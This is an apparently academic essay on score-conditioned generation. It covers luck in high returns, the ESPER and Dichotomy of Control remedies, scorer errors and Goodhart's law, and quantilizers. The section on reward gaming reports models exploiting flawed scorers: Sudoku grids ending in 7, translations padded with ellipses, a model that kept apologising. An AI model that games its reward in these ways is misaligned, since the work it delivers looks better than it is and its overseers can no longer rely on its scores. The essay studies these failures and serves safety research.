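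| Second player | 10% | 100% | 55% |
| Model, temperature 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Model, temperature 0.5 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Model, temperature near 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at temperature 1 cannot do better than the best expert in its data if the experts contribute equally to every kind of position, because the model's expected reward is then the average of theirs. A low temperature amounts to a majority vote, which removes scattered errors but keeps those that most experts share. If 60% of the experts fall into the same trap, a model at temperature 1 falls into it 60% of the time, and one near 0 does so every time.

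To test this, the researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess. Each model received only games by players below a maximum rating of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, and learned to predict the text of the game. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players below 1,000 and below 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500, but they did not exceed their data at a temperature of 1.

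These gains occurred without any request for a higher score or strong play in the input. The training text contained each game's moves and result but no player ratings. A developer whose score-conditioned model outperforms its training data should therefore compare it with a plain imitation model at the same temperature before attributing the improvement to the requested score.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated below 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as removing errors and do not claim to have evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

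The model trained on players below 1,500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the stronger group's moves did vary less. But the two successful models also stopped at around 1,500, so the limit may instead be how much a network of this size can learn from the text of games. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

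## High scores that were due to luck

Recombining steps from different trajectories improves a policy if a step that earned 5 points once will earn 5 points again, but it may not when chance affects the result. For example, everyone who has won a lottery bought a ticket, but buying tickets loses money on average. A high return is then evidence of good luck as well as good choices, so a model that imitates the choices will not necessarily get the same return.

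The chain rule separates the two. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to and including state $s_t$, and count each reward as part of the state that follows it. Among the episodes that start in $s_1$ and earn a return of $g$, a trajectory $\tau$ then has probability

$$P_\beta(\tau \mid s_1, g) \;=\; \underbrace{\prod_t P_\beta(a_t \mid h_t, g)}_{\text{choices}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_t P_\beta(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)}_{\text{events}} .$$

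In score-conditioned training, the model learns the first product. The second product describes how the environment behaved in the episodes that earned $g$, and no policy controls it. When the model acts, the next state follows the environment's ordinary probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, whatever score was requested. If transitions are random, the episodes with high returns are a lucky sample, and the model's own episodes will be less lucky.

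### The states in successful episodes

Russo notes that the states in successful episodes differ from those that the conditioned policy visits, and this difference can be large. Suppose a delivery robot meets clear roads on half its days and traffic jams on the other half. The behaviour policy delivers on time on 90% of the clear days and 10% of the jammed ones. Half of all its deliveries succeed, and 90% of those successes happen on clear days.

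A robot trained on the successful days still meets a jam on half its days, because it can't affect the traffic. Jams are therefore five times as common on its days as in its training examples. This makes $M$ equal to 5 in Russo's bound on the error of a trained model, so for the same training loss, the bound allows an error in the success rate about 2.2 times as large ($\sqrt{5}$) as it would without chance.

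### A sure 0.9 against a small chance of 1

The traffic made the policy harder to learn, but luck can also make a policy bad even when it is learned exactly. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a single choice between two actions, which the behaviour policy takes equally often. One action always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the choice is between a guaranteed 0.9 and a one in ten chance of 1.

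If we ask for a return of 1, the sure action gets probability zero, because it never pays exactly 1. The formula gives the gamble a probability of

$$0.5 \times \frac{0.1}{0.05} = 1 .$$

The conditioned policy therefore gambles every time and earns 0.1 on average, while the behaviour policy earned 0.5. Unlimited data would not change this, because gambling is the best way to get exactly 1, which is what was requested. The problem is the request, and asking for 0.9 would select the sure action every time.

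A user who knows only the best score in the data would probably ask for 1. Some methods for choosing a supported target would also select 1. In this dataset 5% of episodes earned 1, so the rule of Ding and colleagues would set the target at 1 if the minimum coverage were 2%. With a minimum of 10%, the target would be a score of at least 0.9, and the policy would take the sure action 91% of the time. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes the initial target for a Decision Transformer as generally set even higher, above the highest return that is theoretically possible.

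Choosing a better target doesn't always help. In a variant by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, both actions give a reward of either 1 or 0. The good action gives 1 with probability 0.9, but the behaviour policy takes it only 10% of the time. The bad action gives 1 with probability 0.1, and the policy takes it the other 90% of the time. Good actions and lucky bad ones therefore produce equally many 1s, since $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$. A model asked for 1 takes each action half the time and averages 0.5. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, gives an average of about 0.11. Always taking the good action would average 0.9.

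In this variant, conditioning still improved on the behaviour policy's 0.18, as Russo's guarantee implies when the score records only success or failure. The policy in the first example got worse because the highest score came from a much worse action than a slightly lower, more common score did.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a case in which even the ideal target fails. An agent chooses at random among three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The milder gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A target of 1 is exactly what the best policy earns, yet a third of the episodes that earned 1 came from this gamble. The conditioned policy repeats it a third of the time and averages

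$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) \approx -0.17 .$$

### When a high threshold helps

Russo shows that a high threshold can also increase the gain, even in a random environment. He compares such a threshold with the faithful labels described earlier, under which each output counts as a success with probability equal to its rescaled score. Let $A$, $V$ and $\mathcal I$ be the advantage, success probability and action-influence under those labels, and let $\tilde A$, $\tilde V$ and $\tilde{\mathcal I}$ be the same quantities when success means passing the threshold.

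Conditioning on the threshold changes each action's probability by a factor of $1 + \tilde A/\tilde V$. The resulting gain in the true score is the average of $A\tilde A/\tilde V$, which is the covariance of the two advantages divided by $\tilde V$. With faithful labels, the gain is the variance of $A$ divided by $V$. Dividing one by the other gives Russo's Proposition 7.1:

$$\frac{\text{gain from the threshold}}{\text{gain from faithful labels}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{\tilde{\mathcal I}}{\mathcal I}}\;\times\;\operatorname{Corr}(A, \tilde A) .$$

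The square root measures how much more sharply the threshold separates the actions than the original score does. The correlation measures whether the actions that pass the threshold more often are also the ones with better average scores. A negative correlation turns the gain into a loss. The proposition holds for any success criterion, so we can also apply it to exact targets in the choice between a sure 0.9 and a gamble:

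| Success means | Relative sharpness | Correlation | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| A score of at least 0.9 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.83 |
| A score of exactly 0.9 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.90 |
| A score of exactly 1 | 1.25 | −1 | 0.10 |

Asking for a score of exactly 0.9 and asking for exactly 1 separate the actions equally sharply, but favour opposite actions. Compared with the behaviour policy's average score of 0.5, asking for 0.9 raises the average by 0.4 and asking for 1 lowers it by 0.4.

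Russo's larger example has 100 arms, each paying a random reward between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, but their rewards are mostly close to 0 or close to 1. The remaining arm reliably pays around 0.9. The behaviour policy picks arms uniformly. Calculating the effect of conditioning from his distributions gives approximately:

| Success means | Chance for the reliable arm | Average chance for the others | Share of pulls on the reliable arm | Average reward |
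|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful labels | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| A reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| A reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works well because the reliable arm nearly always passes it and the volatile arms usually don't, so the gain is about two and a half times the gain from faithful labels. At 0.99 the volatile arms pass more often than the reliable one, and the policy gets worse. By this calculation, the threshold starts to make the policy worse at around 0.97, which is not far above the best arm's average reward. The changes are small in absolute terms because the best arm is one of a hundred and the rest all average 0.5. In the choice between two actions, the same mechanism lowered the average reward by 0.4.

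The best threshold depends on how each action's rewards vary, so a developer cannot determine it from the scores. The remedies below therefore change the label so that luck no longer affects it.

### ESPER: labelling with average outcomes

If each gamble in the data were labeled with its average payout instead of its actual payout, asking for a high number would no longer select lucky gambles. In 2019, Schmidhuber suggested using expected returns for random environments, as Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*. But it is hard to decide which trajectories to average together. In a long game almost no two are alike, and grouping them by result would put the lucky ones in their own group.

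Paster and colleagues derive a condition for a good grouping. With unlimited data and exact learning, a conditioned policy reliably achieves a goal if and only if knowing that an episode achieved it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. In the formula at the start of this section, the events must have the same probabilities with or without the condition. Their method, ESPER, looks for such a grouping in three stages:

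1. A network assigns each trajectory to a cluster. A second network uses the cluster label to help predict the agent's actions, and a third uses it to help predict the next state. Training favours labels that improve the prediction of actions and penalises labels that improve the prediction of states.
2. Another network learns the average return of each cluster.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned policy trains on the recorded states and actions, with the cluster's average return in place of the actual return.

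The penalty in the first stage keeps luck from affecting the labels. On its own, it would put every trajectory in one cluster, but the reward for predicting actions prevents that. In the three-action example, each action can form its own cluster, so only the action that always earns a reward gets a label of 1.

Paster and colleagues tested the method on that example and on two games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent has a 20% chance of neglecting the rightmost column, and part of the data comes from a player who always drops pieces there. That player sometimes wins only because the opponent failed to block. In their version of 2048, a sliding puzzle where new tiles appear at random, the agent earns 1 point for building a 128 tile. The researchers tuned the target for each conditioned method and averaged the results over three random seeds. The highest possible average is 1 in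 every task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's text gives the Decision Transformer's ceiling in Connect Four as 0.2, not 0.8, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The evidence from 2048 is clearer. Increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps did not improve the Decision Transformer, as one would expect if the label is the problem. ESPER's actual win rate also followed the requested one, from 30% to 80%.

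ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds, because without one the third network cannot detect luck in the labels. Its adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and different runs can produce different clusters. In the three-action task, runs whose labels still helped predict the next state produced worse agents. This result supports the theory but also shows that the clustering can fail.

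### Dichotomy of Control: conditioning on what the agent can influence

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) identifies further weaknesses in ESPER. ESPER removes information about random transitions but not about random rewards. Two very different ways of acting can also have the same average return, so a policy that receives only the average may mix them.

They also found a flaw in ESPER's original theorem. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row, each between 0 and 1, and both first choices lead to the same middle state. One cluster contains the episodes 0-0 and 1-1, and the other contains 0-1 and 1-0. The environment is not random, so ESPER's condition holds. But a policy that receives only the current state has no record of its first choice, so when it is conditioned on the first cluster, half of the episodes it produces belong to the other cluster. A policy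 that receives the whole history avoids this problem.

Their own method drops the return as a label. A network summarises the future of each trajectory in a code $z$, and the policy learns to predict actions from the history and the code. The code may contain information about the agent's later actions, but not about chance events. Yang and colleagues express this with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when they are independent:

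$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t\,;\,z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}\,;\,z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0 .$$

The code must contain no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action provide. In practice, training penalizes violations.

The method also learns from the data which codes are likely from the starting state and the average return $V(z)$ that follows each code. To act, the method samples several codes, keeps the one with the highest $V(z)$, and conditions the policy on it for the whole episode, so the user no longer states a score. Because $V(z)$ averages over luck, the search maximises only over choices.

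Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's true average return equals $V(z)$ if the constraints hold exactly, the data reflect the real environment, and the networks fit perfectly. The proof uses the split into choices and events. Under the constraints, events have the same probabilities given $z$ as in the environment, so a policy that reproduces the choices reproduces the entire distribution of trajectories. Unlike ESPER's original theorem, this guarantee concerns only the average return. A version of it holds for policies that see only the current state.

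Dichotomy of Control tested its method on the variant in which no target works, using 1,000 recorded choices. Conditioning on a return of 1 and imitating only the episodes that earned 1 both produced a policy that was equally likely to choose each action, so filtering does not protect against luck either. The paper's method came close to the best possible average at every level of randomness tested. A code for the good action has an average return of 0.9, so the method selects it if it appears in the sample. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, only a tenth of the codes are for the good action, but 50 draws would miss all of them about 0.5% of the time.

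In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice and sometimes slips sideways. Yang and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories from a fairly good player and replaced some of its actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, the Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. With 70%, it was hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably. A method that limits how much information about the future the code contains, without distinguishing choices from luck, did no better than the Decision Transformer on the poorest data. On simulated robots with added noise, both methods that use codes generally beat the Decision Transformer, and the benefit of Dichotomy of Control was clearest on harder tasks such as controlling a humanoid.

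These experiments did not include ESPER, so they don't show which remedy works better. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not solve stitching.

### Research since 2025

Neither remedy appears to have been independently re-tested in 2025 or 2026. Recent theoretical work has instead examined how much randomness ordinary conditioning can tolerate. Štrupl and colleagues study systems that repeatedly collect new data by acting on their own requests. They prove that these systems behave near-optimally when the environment is close enough to deterministic, provided that certain conditions hold or each update mixes in some random behaviour. In an environment that is already random, a tiny change in its probabilities can make the chance of reaching the goal jump. The proofs assume a finite environment and exact learning. "Optimal" here means reaching the requested goal as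 often as possible, so the result does not protect someone who requests a score of 1 that only a gamble can produce.

*Generative Value Classifier* (2026) uses a return-conditioned model to estimate the value of each action, rather than conditioning on a high return. It applies Bayes' rule to turn the probability of an action given each return into the probability of each return given the action, then takes the mean of that distribution as the action's estimated value. In the first example, the gamble accounts for every return of 1 and every return of 0, which make up 5% and 45% of all episodes. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 10% and 90%, so the gamble is worth 0.1, while the sure action is worth 0.9. Conditioning on a return of 1 favours the gamble, but averaging over all returns with the same probabilities correctly favours the sure action. The method also trains these averages against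 a separate estimate of future reward, so it is closer to Q-learning than to score-conditioned generation.

### Chance in text generation

The problems in this section do not arise when a language model gives a single answer and the scoring rule is consistent. The model's transitions are deterministic. Sampling makes the output vary, but the model sets the probabilities, so this randomness is part of its choices. The prompt may be easy or hard by chance, but the model conditions on it as part of the state.

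High scores can be due to luck when something other than the model adds to the text. A search engine may give different results for the same query, and a program that depends on a remote server may work on one run and fail on the next. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks that are random in practice, since the model doesn't control the other person's replies. Suppose a coding assistant can use a slow method that always earns an 8, or a fast one that earns a 10 if a server responds in time and a 0 if it doesn't. The server responds in time on one attempt in ten. If asked for a 10, the assistant will choose the fast method every time and earn 1 on average.

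The split into choices and events also affects which tokens developers should train the model on. Training on the user's turns in high-scoring conversations teaches the model how users behave when conversations go well, so a model that then writes both sides would produce an unusually cooperative user. Similarly, a model trained on tool results learns that a search is likely to return something helpful when the score is high. Restricting the training loss to the model's own tokens keeps the model from learning to predict these events, but the choices it learns still come from conversations with lucky replies and results.

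Inconsistent ratings also make the final reward random, even for a single answer. If an unusual style earns a 10 from one rater in ten and low marks from the rest, while a careful style always earns a 9, a request for a 10 selects the unusual style.

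## High scores that were due to errors in the scoring

When an inconsistent scorer gives an answer a 10 by chance, a second rating will usually expose the error, but it won't if the scorer makes the same mistake every time. If a scorer always overrates long answers, a model asked for a 10 can get one by writing a long answer. The achieved score then matches the requested one, and only a separate judgement of the answers would show a problem.

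A score of this kind is a proxy score, a measurement that stands in for the quality actually wanted. Let $U$ be the proxy score, $V$ the true quality and $X$ the scorer's error:

$$U = V + X .$$

Asking for a high $U$ selects outputs for which the sum of quality and error is large. How much of that sum is quality depends on how quality and error vary and whether they are related. The calculations below assume that the model has learned the conditional distribution exactly, so any shortfall in quality relative to the requested score comes from the scoring.

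### Normally distributed errors

Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0. Quality has variance 1 and the error has variance $\sigma^2$. Among outputs with a measured score of $u$, the probability density of quality $v$ is proportional to

$$e^{-v^2/2} \times e^{-(u-v)^2/2\sigma^2} .$$

The first factor reflects how common quality $v$ is, and the second how common the error is that would turn $v$ into $u$. Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal distribution, with mean

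$$\mathbb E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{1+\sigma^2} .$$

If the error also has variance 1, an output that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the other 2 points are error. If the error variance is only 0.25, the expected quality is 3.2. About one output in 430 scores 4 or more with the noisier scorer, and about one in 5,800 with the more accurate one.

Expected quality rises linearly with the score. With the noisier scorer, doubling the request from 4 to 8 doubles the expected quality from 2 to 4. The gap between score and quality also doubles, from 2 to 4, so a widening gap does not prove that higher requests do harm. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, call a proxy like this inefficient but not doomed. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

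### Heavy-tailed errors

When quality and error are normally distributed and vary equally, a high score nearly always includes some quality, because extreme values of a normal distribution become rare so quickly. Of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least five above it. A total of 8 is therefore much more likely to come from two 4s than from an 8 and a 0.

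In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$ for large $x$. One value in a million exceeds 100, but two independent values both exceed 50 only about once in 16 billion pairs. A very high sum of two such values therefore usually contains one extreme value and one ordinary one. If a score is the sum of quality and error, and error has the heavier tail, a very high score usually combines an extreme error with ordinary quality.

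A scorer that occasionally malfunctions has a similar effect. Suppose quality is again normal with variance 1, and the scorer measures it exactly for 999 outputs in 1,000 but adds a random number between −10 and 10 for the other one. Malfunctions contribute the same density at every score in the table, $0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{20} = 0.00005$, while the density of accurate scores falls steeply as the score rises.

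| Score requested | Share of matching outputs that are malfunctions | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1% | 2.97 |
| 4 | 27% | 2.91 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.14 |
| 6 | more than 99.9% | 0.00 |

Raising the requested score from 3 to 5 lowers the expected quality from almost 3 to almost 0. This drop is hard to predict from the average size of the error, because the scorer is exactly right 99.9% of the time. The errors in this example stop at 10, so a score of 12 would again require some quality, but errors with a true heavy tail have no such limit.

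Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for requests of the form "at least $t$". Their Theorem 5 makes these assumptions:

- Quality and error are independent, and quality has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost always responsible.
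- Quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. For some $p > 1$, the chance that quality exceeds $t$, multiplied by $t^p$, becomes negligible compared with the chance that the error exceeds $t$.

Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb E[V] ,$$

so an extreme request gives the same average quality as no request at all. Expected quality may rise at first, then fall back towards the average as the threshold goes up. Theorem 6 covers light tails. If the chance that the error exceeds $t+1$ becomes negligible compared with the chance that it exceeds $t$, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises.

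"Catastrophic" overstates a return to average quality. If quality and error are independent, requiring a minimum score cannot push average quality below what it would be without the requirement, because a better output needs less upward error to pass the threshold. If quality has the heavier tail, a very high score usually comes from high quality, and asking for one works well. If the tails are equally heavy, a very high score is due almost entirely to quality or almost entirely to error, with equal probability.

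Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, networks trained to predict how people would rate a text. One model scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. One test on scores for random token sequences gave a less clear result. A search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing extreme enough to suggest catastrophic Goodhart. They conclude that the models are consistent with light-tailed error. However, they measured the tails of the score, not of the error, and could search only a tiny part of the possible texts. Scores limited to a scale from 1 to 10 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but errors can still account for most of the 10s.

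### When errors depend on quality

According to the theorem, asking for higher scores should be safe when scoring errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Yet Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising against reward models eventually lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors were related to quality, so the theorem did not apply. They allow that those reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

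Thomas and Kwa had already called independence a strong assumption. They consider asking a language model for research plans that people would rate highly. Ambitious plans may vary more in true value and be harder to judge, so large rating errors would cluster among them. High-value work can also be easy to judge, since a computer can check a formal proof however clever it is.

A reader's review of their post objects that a proxy often works in familiar situations and fails altogether in unfamiliar ones, a pattern that independent noise models poorly. A smile usually shows that a person is happy, but the number of smiles in the world would be a poor measure of happiness if most of them were on dolls. Similarly, an expert may judge ordinary proposals well and still be fooled by one written to manipulate experts.

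A high score can be misleading even when the scorer is unbiased and its errors are normally distributed. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the scorer is exact except when quality is between −1 and 1. In that range, it adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. Almost all scores of 5 or more come from there, and their expected quality is about 0.36.

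The paper has quality approaching 0 as the threshold rises. It should approach 1, because an output at the top of the noisy range needs the smallest error to reach the threshold. The paper's point still holds, because quality stays bounded however high the requested score, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent and had equally light tails.

### A scorer that prefers long answers

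Many scoring errors are systematic. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, reports that people tend to prefer long answers to concise ones and that reward models can learn this preference.

Suppose half of 1,000 answers are long, and 10% are excellent whatever their length. The scorer recognises quality but is too generous to long answers:

| Kind of answer | Number | Chance of a top mark | Number with a top mark |
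|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, short | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Excellent, long | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Ordinary, short | 450 | 2% | 9 |
| Ordinary, long | 450 | 20% | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 17.4% | 174 |

By Bayes' rule, asking for a top mark raises the share of excellent answers from 10% to 43%, because 75 of the 174 top marks went to them. Because the scorer is biased toward long answers, the request also raises their share from 50% to 78%, in the same way that it raises the share of excellent ones.

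If the scorer treated long answers as it treats short ones, 77% of the answers with a top mark would be excellent. The bias makes that share much lower, though asking for a top mark still improves on the original 10%. A model that has learned the conditional distribution imperfectly may do worse, since length is much easier to imitate than quality.

A developer who knows about the bias can specify length in the request. Of the 39 short answers with a top mark, 30 are excellent, so asking for "short, with a top mark" brings the share of excellent answers back up to 77%. Evaluators similarly control for length when they compare models. These corrections work only for a bias that somebody has noticed and can measure.

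The relation between a feature and quality can also change after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides a reward into a true part and a spurious part, and points out that optimisation can favour outputs with a high spurious part if the two parts are related differently when the model is used than in the rating data. For example, long answers might deserve their high scores when careful people write them, but not once a model learns to pad.

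### Reward gaming

A scorer can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still badly damage the model trained on it. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) showed this with Sudoku, whose answers a program can check. A small network received the first part of a completed grid as a sequence of numbers and had to write the rest.

One scorer was trained on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of the whole dataset) were invalid grids that had been deliberately mislabelled. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the dataset did. The scorer was 99.3% accurate on held-out data from the same source, but it accepted every one of 1,000 other invalid grids that ended in 7.

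The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the generator to raise this score. Soon about 85% of its grids ended in 7. The average score rose above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid at any point in training. The held-out test had not revealed the problem because very few of its grids ended in 7, whereas the generator could produce such grids at any frequency.

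As a check, Pang and colleagues also trained a generator to imitate the 500,000 grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones. This method, top-fraction imitation, in the ideal case gives the same result as requesting a valid grid from a model trained on all the data. The generator produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. A perfect imitator would end only 0.1% of its grids in 7, so most of the generator's failures must have come from imperfect imitation.

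The contrast depends on how rare the misleading grids were. Suppose instead that a weak generator had produced the data, that 10% of the grids were valid and another 10% were invalid but ended in 7, and that the scorer accepted only these two groups. Half of the accepted grids would be invalid. Conditioning preserves the mix of correctly and wrongly accepted grids in the data, so half the grids from a model asked for a valid one would be invalid too.

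The researchers found other versions of the failure. In one, nearly all the invalid training grids repeated a number in the bottom row (the last nine cells), which never happens in a valid grid. The scorer was 99.9% accurate on held-out data, but early in training 93% of the generator's grids with no repeated number in that row were still invalid, and the scorer gave these an average score of 0.98. In a translation experiment with expert annotations, the scorer learned to give an ellipsis close to the maximum reward, and more than three quarters of the generator's translations eventually contained one.

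These were small networks, and in the Sudoku experiments the researchers chose whichever penalty for departing from the original model gave the highest proxy score. The results therefore show how badly reinforcement learning can go wrong with an accurate scorer, but provide little evidence of how often it does.

### Errors among the best outputs

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a scorer's accuracy matters most at the top of the scale. It analyses reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, where the scorer puts some outputs in the wrong order. If the scorer misorders the best outputs, quality may look acceptable while the model stays close to the original, but it collapses as the model moves further away. The result soon approaches the best possible if the scorer ranks the top 10% of outputs correctly, even when it misgrades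 the rest.

If a scorer reverses the order of the best half of outputs, a request for the top 1% of scores returns outputs that are only just better than the median. The same request still returns the true top 1% if the scorer reverses the order of only the worst half.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how accurate a real scorer was in each region. They had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria, and a smaller model check which criteria an answer met. They compared the resulting scores with GPT-4.1's own choice between two answers:

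| Scorer | Agreement on pairs of stronger answers | Agreement on pairs of weaker answers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rubric | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 49.2% | 68.9% |

Ties counted as disagreements, so the 40.3% does not mean the initial rubric preferred the worse answer more than half the time. Ties are still a problem for conditioning, because identical labels give the model no information about which answer is better.

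GPT-4.1 refines a rubric by comparing two high-scoring answers and adding criteria that distinguish them. For a patient with serious symptoms, for example, one new criterion required the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed. With rubrics refined on four varied pairs of excellent answers, a trained model's win rate against a stronger model on medical questions rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. In longer training, models that used the initial rubrics improved early and then quickly got worse, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so these figures measure agreement with one judge and may not reflect people's preferences.

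*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same failure, rising proxy scores with falling quality, across training methods and model sizes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies. The language model trained on it kept apologising until training collapsed. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that a scorer for robot videos performed worse on one subset of behaviour than it did overall, and that optimisation made that subset more common.

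This evidence all comes from optimisation, so it does not show how often asking for a high score would fail. A conditioned model would also produce apologies, but only in proportion to how often they appeared in the high-scoring answers in its data.

### Why a common high score may be safer than the highest

That difference is the basis of an argument for asking for a score that is high but regularly attained, instead of training a model to get the highest score it can:

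1. Every practical scorer makes mistakes, and gives some outputs much higher scores than they deserve.
2. Undeserved scores make up a larger share of the most extreme scores than of the high scores that good outputs regularly receive.
3. The people who produced the data seldom exploited the scorer's mistakes, so most of their outputs with a regular high score deserved it.
4. A conditioned model imitates the outputs that received the requested score. A maximiser looks for whatever scores highest, however rare it was in the data.
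5. A request for a regular high score therefore exploits the scorer's mistakes less than maximisation does.

The example of the malfunctioning scorer supports the argument well. If we request a score of 3, only 1% of the matching examples come from malfunctions, but almost all of the highest scores do.

The second premise isn't always true. If errors are normally distributed and independent, error makes up the same fraction of every expected score, so asking for a lower score reduces quality without making the score more trustworthy. The third premise is false for scoring mistakes that already raise scores in the data. In the long-answer example, 52% of the top marks went to ordinary long answers, and the top mark was a fairly common score.

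The fourth premise holds only if the model has learned the conditional distribution well, which is harder than learning to write one kind of answer that scores highly. It also holds only if the training data include examples with the requested score. Without them, the model has nothing to imitate, and the argument gives no reason to expect ordinary behaviour.

Sam Marks, in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, gives another reason to prefer imitation, which is that human behaviour reflects wishes that the score leaves out. If people never knocked over a vase while doing a task, a model that imitates their best attempts is unlikely to knock one over, even if the score ignores vases.

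### Quantilizers

A quantilizer makes the argument precise. Jessica Taylor proposed it while a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution $\gamma$ over possible actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their probability under $\gamma$.

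This is success conditioning with a success rate of $q$, so it can make an action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be a cost that the score does not measure. The expected cost under the quantilizer $\pi_q$ then satisfies

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a) .$$

With $q$ = 1%, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If people cause a certain kind of accident once in a million tasks, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. If they cause it once in 50 tasks, the bound allows an accident every time. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, and Taylor shows that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee.

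If a model has learned the distribution exactly, asking it for a score in the top 1% makes it a quantilizer with the behaviour policy as $\gamma$. For an exact target score, $q$ is replaced by coverage, which is the fraction of outputs that receive that score. Asking for a score that one output in 20 receives can raise the expected cost by a factor of at most 20. For a score that one in 10,000 receives, the factor can be as high as 10,000, and for an unseen score the bound is infinite. Coverage therefore measures how "regularly attained" a score is.

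The malfunctioning scorer shows how close the cost can come to the bound. Malfunctions affect 0.1% of all outputs, and treating each one as a cost of 1 gives:

| Outputs requested | Highest share of malfunctions allowed by the bound | Actual share | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 0.4% | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 4% | 2.58 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 34% | 2.35 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | almost 100% | 0.49 |

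Of these four requests, asking for the top 1% gives the best quality. A developer who saw only the scores could not tell this, because the average score increases with each row of the table.

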